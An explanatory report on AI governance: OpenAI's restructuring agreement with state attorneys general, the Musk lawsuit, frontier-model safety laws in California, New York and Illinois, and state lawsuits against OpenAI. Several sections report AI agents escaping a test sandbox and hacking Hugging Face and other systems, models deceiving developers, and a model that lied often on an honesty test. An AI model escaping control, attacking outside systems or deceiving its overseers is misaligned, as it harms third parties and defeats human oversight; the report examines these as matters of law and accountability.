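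Bonta could also try to reopen the deal. Under paragraphs 22 and 28, he relied on information from OpenAI in agreeing not to object, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had withheld something important, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. But few judges would want to undo a trillion-dollar company's structure years later, particularly after it had sold shares to the public.

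Both attorneys general can still sue the foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. Not For Private Gain quoted Jennings as saying after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Musk v. OpenAI and the limits of private enforcement

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to enforce its charitable promises himself. His 2024 lawsuit accused OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026).

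The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

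Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground because the jury had to decide the factual dispute.

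The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). His case shows that a donor can get such a claim to trial, but the court did not settle whether a donor who attached no written conditions could win.

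The attorney general has much longer to sue. California's Supervision Act allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta's office may have until 2029 to challenge even the 2019 transfer. The memorandum would not obviously prevent such a challenge, since Bonta promised only not to object to the 2025 restructuring.

Musk's other interests also complicated his claim to speak for the public. He owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff. An ordinary ChatGPT user would not have had these conflicts of interest but almost certainly would have had no right to sue. Still, the trial forced OpenAI's directors to testify under oath, and their testimony is some of the best public evidence about how the new structure works.

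### The first year under the memorandum

Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He added that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has real power, but the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays were or whether they came before the memorandum.

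The evidence from July 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its report that September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes, and it found no public sign that the foundation had any dedicated staff to oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that ensures safety. That division of labor is close to the one in the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI had supposedly abandoned.

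Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but does not require the foundation to request them. A board content with part-time oversight could therefore leave the committee short of help without clearly breaching the terms.

Not For Private Gain checked twenty commitments and rated thirteen as compliant or presumed compliant. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: deciding safety questions based on the mission alone, providing the foundation with resources, and keeping a majority of independent directors. "Presumed" often meant only that nothing public suggested a breach. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's head office is still in San Francisco, but not what its directors considered when they approved a model. Bonta's staff can ask about that in their private quarterly meetings. The company's first annual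 report, due around the end of October, had not appeared when the group wrote.

The overlap between the two boards has drawn the most criticism. At first Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paragraph 14 required a second within a year, and on 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published around the deal's first anniversary, counted two such directors out of eleven and called this the bare minimum. OpenAI had agreed to only two, so the complaint is really about the terms Bonta accepted. Christiano has the expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for the year before.

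The same report card marked OpenAI down for removing safety from its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) had reported that the word "safely" disappeared around the time of the restructuring. The removal is probably not a breach, because Paragraph 3 protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

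A more serious accusation concerns the directors' own money. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wrote to Bonta during the trial to ask him to revisit the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the board's independence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The week after the verdict, the coalition wrote again about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The letter accused them of self-dealing under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The report card valued the contract at $20 billion.

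Owning shares in a supplier does not prove self-dealing. Much depends on whether the interested directors stepped aside and whether OpenAI paid a fair price, and the coalition's public statements do not establish either. Section 5233 applies to nonprofits chartered in California, so Bonta might have to rely on Delaware's equivalent rules. In its 2025 letter to him, OpenAI said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

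These complaints reflect a disagreement about whether pursuing profit also serves the mission. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation controls the business and both have the same mission. Taylor added that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation will be able to give away. Not For Private Gain sees this financial link as a danger. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people who can halt a release a reason not to.

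The group also regretted that the attorneys general did not save two features of the old structure, which capped investors' profits and reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The caps are now gone, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then. Not For Private Gain still judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. That seems fair, though the plan was easy to improve on.

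Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement. In September 2026 he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). When he sued over the Hugging Face attack two months later, he named the foundation as a defendant but relied on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, according to the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He probably chose the unfair competition law partly because it provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not.

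### Whether the same method could work on other developers

OpenAI is the only leading American developer controlled by a charity. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, and SpaceX's investors never pledged xAI to charity. In 2025, OpenAI complained to Bonta that it had to compete with companies that had no charitable mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest equivalent, but it elects directors and does not own charitable property.

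Some nonprofits do train AI models. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is one, but its models have been far smaller than those of the leading companies. If a charity owned shares in Anthropic or Google, an attorney general could stop it from wasting those shares but could not tell the company how to test its models.

Founders of new AI companies now have a good reason not to start with a charity, since they could spend a year negotiating with two states if they later wanted ordinary investors. If OpenAI's foundation gave up its Class N shares, Bonta and Jennings would lose most of the influence over AI models that charity law has given them, though they would still supervise one of the world's richest charities.

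## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

Charity law gave two attorneys general influence over one company, but three state statutes cover every company that trains a large enough AI model: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each statute requires large developers to publish and follow their own rules for handling catastrophic risk, but none sets a level of safety that models must reach.

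California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. In 2026 New York's legislature replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one much closer to California's law, partly to give developers a common standard. Both parties supported SB 315 in Illinois, where it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

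The table compares the texts of the three laws, as given in the AGORA AI legislation database's entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
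| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | With each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
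| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who sues for violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
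| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### Which developers the laws cover

The threshold of 10^26 operations counts the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

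Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the threshold. The company then spends another 5 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning, which is further training to improve the model at particular tasks. All three laws count fine-tuning, so the total is now 1.01 × 10^26 and the company is a frontier developer.

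A company that only uses or hosts someone else's model, or builds products on it, is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The status of a startup that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it a little is less clear, but it probably would not be one either, because California and New York count the computing power "the person has used".

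The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger, because better training methods can produce a similar model with fewer operations. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations a company used. Only the legislature can update SB 53's definitions, but the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to do so. The department must also consider whether outsiders could check who meets the definitions.

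The revenue test for large developers counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not qualify as a large developer. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about each model it released. But the penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large developers, so the startup would face no fine under them for failing to do so.

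### What ties a model to a state

The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else, so a developer in Paris is covered if it offers its model to New Yorkers, even if it trained the model in Norway. Training or running a model in New York would also be enough. Illinois's registration rule uses similar wording.

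SB 53 has no such clause and covers any "person" who trains a frontier model. A court would probably still look for some connection to California, since the Constitution limits what a state can do beyond its borders. For a developer based elsewhere, the obvious connection is offering the model to Californians.

SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule from 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot set its own catastrophic-risk rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters there. Illinois likewise prevents Chicago from regulating frontier models by reserving that power for the state. Companies that want a single national law similarly argue that it should override state rules.

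### What developers must publish and report

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics. For example, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

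The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes cases where a chatbot encourages one person's suicide or a model puts thousands of people out of work.

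A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that companies already publish with most models, can serve as the transparency report. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

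Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state must agree to the change. Officials may learn more from these summaries than from the public reports, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

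All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or altering it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Many serious incidents would not qualify because they hurt nobody and cause far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according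 to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers only staff whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an advertising product must rely on more general whistleblower law. In a California lawsuit, the employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

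New York's final act omits whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it creates an office that can write further rules on what developers must report or publish. California's emergency office has no comparable power, so New York's requirements may grow faster.

New York and Illinois also make large developers register, name their major owners and pay the cost of running the system. A developer that operates without registering can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That would not force a large company to comply if it had a strong reason to resist.

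Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and met the law's other transparency requirements. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

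California and New York can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole act, but only if that standard also required comparable audits.

### Why California lets companies write the rules

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and build in a way to shut models down. Developers would also have had to assess risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, though SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out models by size.

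The California Report (Bommasani and colleagues), which Newsom requested after the veto, bases its recommendations on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but those who wait for better evidence may act too late. The companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design the safeguards but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check their claims. Legislators can then use this information to write better laws.

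That argument is reasonable but not neutral, since the Carnegie report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California Report. There was probably a political reason too. The large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so they could not easily argue that a law requiring them to do so was unworkable. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented SB 53 as a way to put those voluntary commitments into law.

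Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon by asking it twenty easy questions. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that this was not a reasonable safeguard. Under SB 53, the developer has probably complied if its framework promised twenty easy questions. It could still break the law by calling the test thorough, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

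### Weak rules and missing checks

A company that must follow whatever safety policy it publishes has a good reason to promise less. Gallagher cites Anthropic as evidence of this problem in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises. Anthropic had a voluntary policy that tied particular safeguards to particular capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document to satisfy the law. That document defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's more detailed promises remained voluntary.

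Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its lawyers may just have been careful. But if even a supporter of the law keeps its specific promises out of the binding document, other companies are unlikely to include theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed from its voluntary policy a promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

Companies can also loosen a rule they are about to break. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued the limit did not apply to coding models. Today a release like that could violate SB 53. But xAI could raise the limit to 75% first, and the statute seems to allow it up to 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

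Another objection is that California has no regular way to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which lobbies for stricter AI rules, also quotes Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

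Supporters of the law reply that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher largely accepts this, but points out that companies don't write the accounting rules their auditors apply; an expert body does, under federal supervision. A similar body could set standards for AI. The Illinois audits will help check whether developers follow their own rules, but they do much less to fix weak rules. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran all twenty of its easy test questions, but cannot require harder ones.

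### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

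OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It argued that the framework required the safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous but said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and staff judgment.

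Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This counts against OpenAI's defense but does not settle the matter, because a programmer may supervise a long task closely.

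To win in court, California's attorney general would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53. It presumably was, since the company did not publish a separate framework for the law until May. He would then have to convince a judge that the Midas Project had read it correctly. If he did, an honest misreading would not excuse OpenAI, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover a developer's failure to follow its framework. Good faith might still reduce the fine, which depends on how severe the violation is.

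Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed in the ten months since.

In September the Midas Project made a new accusation that is easier to check. The framework OpenAI published in May commits it to rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

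OpenAI might argue that the assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra it published under its older Preparedness Framework were enough, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. If OpenAI never rated the models for that risk, it did not do what its new framework promised. If it did rate them, SB 53 required it to summarize the results when it released the models. Bonta would not need to prove that any of the models was dangerous.

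### What enforcement could cost, and what has happened so far

Even a successful lawsuit might cost a large developer very little. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", earns in about 17.5 hours. Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales.

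The total fine depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a judge treated four missing ratings for each of three models as twelve separate violations, the maximum in California would be $12 million. In New York or Illinois it would be $34 million, because the limit per violation rises to $3 million after the first. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $34 million in about 15 hours. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine, since customers would notice and stockholders could use the finding against directors who knowingly allowed the violation.

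California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company by early December 2026, almost a year after the law took effect. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In late September, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena is part of an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models, and that the office is also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more generally. An investigation can take well over a year, so the lack of a lawsuit does not mean that Bonta has cleared OpenAI.

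OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, it urged California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public has learned very little so far from the incident reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents, and the attorney general must produce one about whistleblowers. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

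No state appears to have published such a report early, so people outside the companies and the state government cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to work out, among other questions, how to handle incident information. The January report may not reveal much, because the state must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A few lines describing incidents without naming the companies would probably satisfy the statute.

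## General laws on deception and nuisance: the cases against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. It is the AI industry's best-known accident so far, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it because the law covers only the gravest incidents. State officials responded by using laws on deceptive business practices and public nuisance that are much older than AI.

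### Why SB 53 did not apply

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nobody appears to have estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. It therefore fell outside the parts of SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" that depend on harm.

The remaining part, on models that deceive their developers, comes closer to applying. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out without deceiving anyone, and that cheating on a test does not show the higher risk of catastrophe that the law requires. The second argument is weak, because a model that attacks a company for such a trivial reason might attack a hospital for an equally trivial one.

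OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, although no state rule required it to. A month later it became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

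Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the proposal, though he found it a little funny that OpenAI now presented itself as a supporter of SB 53. A Business Insider writer suspected that OpenAI was also advertising how good its models were at hacking. Both may be right, but the proposal would have fixed a gap. Its wording was narrow, however. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but perhaps not an agent that vandalized a public website, since vandalism exposes nothing confidential.

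OpenAI made its request on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended. California requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote, so legislators had about a week to write one. They do not appear to have passed any such amendment. A newly elected legislature convenes on 7 December and could consider the request.

### Unfair competition under section 17200

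California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The attorney general needs to prove only one of the three. Despite the law's name, the state often uses it to protect consumers rather than competitors.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other federal, state or local law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed its statements and lost money.

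"Unfair" is much vaguer, and California's courts disagree about how to define it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy the legislature has written into law.

*People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General's complaint against the carmaker, cites the sections that provide the main remedies. A judge can order the company to stop the practice and return money to its customers. The judge must also impose a civil penalty for each act of unfair competition, in any amount the judge thinks fair up to $2,500. Since 2024, the attorney general has also been able to seek disgorgement, which means making the company give up its profits from the practice.

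The size of the penalty depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about pelvic implants. The company was fined $1,250 for each of some 242,000 misleading communications, under section 17200 and a related law on false advertising. If a judge counted 80 unsafe tests at OpenAI, the maximum penalty, at $2,500 per violation, would be $200,000 for each defendant. If the judge instead counted a million Californians who had read a misleading promise about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would probably prevent so large a sum.

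### Public nuisance

Public nuisance law began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul smells. California's Civil Code of 1872 defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The state must show that the defendant created or helped create the problem, knowing of the danger. The problem must also interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by comparing the harm with the social value of the defendant's conduct.

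The main remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance at the defendant's expense. After a California court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, they agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million toward removing the hazard.

Judges elsewhere have been less willing to apply this old doctrine to modern industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. OpenAI could not easily use this argument because it was running the agents itself, which makes its position more like that of a factory whose waste has leaked into a river.

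The state may have more trouble meeting the requirement of a shared right. Breaking into Hugging Face's systems injures a private company, which can sue over that itself. California has to show that the tests also endanger the public.

Neither law mentions AI, but "any business practice" includes testing a model, and a nuisance can be almost "anything". A general law can therefore apply to a new kind of accident before legislators have heard of it. In early 2025 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued two legal advisories on how existing state law applied to businesses that develop, sell or use AI. However, neither law contains a technical standard, so a developer has to guess what a judge will consider reasonable.

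### From a letter to a lawsuit

Republican officials acted first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They listed 11 categories of documents that OpenAI should preserve and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

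A letter cannot force a company to do any of this, although a court may later punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday signed the letter, and in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* he warned of the danger when companies release AI systems without enough safeguards. But the accident happened during a test, and one of the two models had not been released.

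The request to stop testing also had a serious drawback, because developers use hacking tests to learn whether their models could carry out a major cyberattack, a risk SB 53 requires large developers to assess. A pause to repair the test environment makes sense, but a long ban would leave OpenAI and the states knowing less about the models.

In September Bonta announced a formal investigation, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to the California Department of Justice. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models five days before the subpoena and resumed the day after it, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarizes California's later complaint.

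*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had followed with its own investigative subpoena, about a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring. Attorney General Kathy Jennings may be able to use the answers both to enforce consumer law and to supervise OpenAI's foundation.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was apparently the first suit by a state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

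### What California alleges

Bonta mainly claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about it. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control. The department also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

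The state also alleges that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious this is depends on what OpenAI counted. Eighty attacks on outside companies would be far worse than eighty cases of an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have. The complaint describes several serious cases, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an attack that gave agents administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

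EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and carried out some 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's reconstruction supports the number of actions. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents had also uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki in May and June.

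Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Since the company had already told him about the 80 cases, the dispute is partly about how much detail he can demand.

Bonta wants the court to end the alleged nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up the resulting profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

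The caption of his complaint cites only section 17200 and Civil Code section 3494, which lets public officials abate a nuisance. He is not suing under SB 53 or for a breach of the 2025 memorandum. SB 53 would have been a poor fit because its reporting rules did not cover the incident and its penalty section provides for fines, not orders to change a company's practices.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If SB 53 required OpenAI to follow that framework, the same failure would violate the statute, and Bonta could use the violation to prove an "unlawful" practice under section 17200.

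OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

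The first part of this reply is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. But other companies' bad practices are no defense to a charge of deception. They might help OpenAI a little against a nuisance claim, where a judge could ask whether anyone in the industry knew how to run such tests more safely.

Deception looks like the stronger claim. Bonta would need to point to specific promises, such as a promise of constant monitoring, because a general statement that a company takes safety seriously is too vague to be false. OpenAI may argue that a technical safety report is not advertising. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's factual statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. OpenAI's statements about how it tests its products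 seem fairly similar.

### Florida's lawsuit and the 42-state investigation

Florida had used the same two kinds of law five months earlier, against quite different harms. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it while OpenAI marketed it as safe and reliable. He sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. He described the case as the first in the nation led by a state (quoted in National Law Review, 2026).

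On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by 42 states (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The subpoena covered documents on health data and on how OpenAI keeps people using its products, among other subjects. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Boone reported that by the time California filed its suit, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users.

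| | California's lawsuit | Florida's lawsuit | 42-state investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Subject | Tests of experimental models | ChatGPT's effects and marketing | Advertising, user data, minors and seniors |
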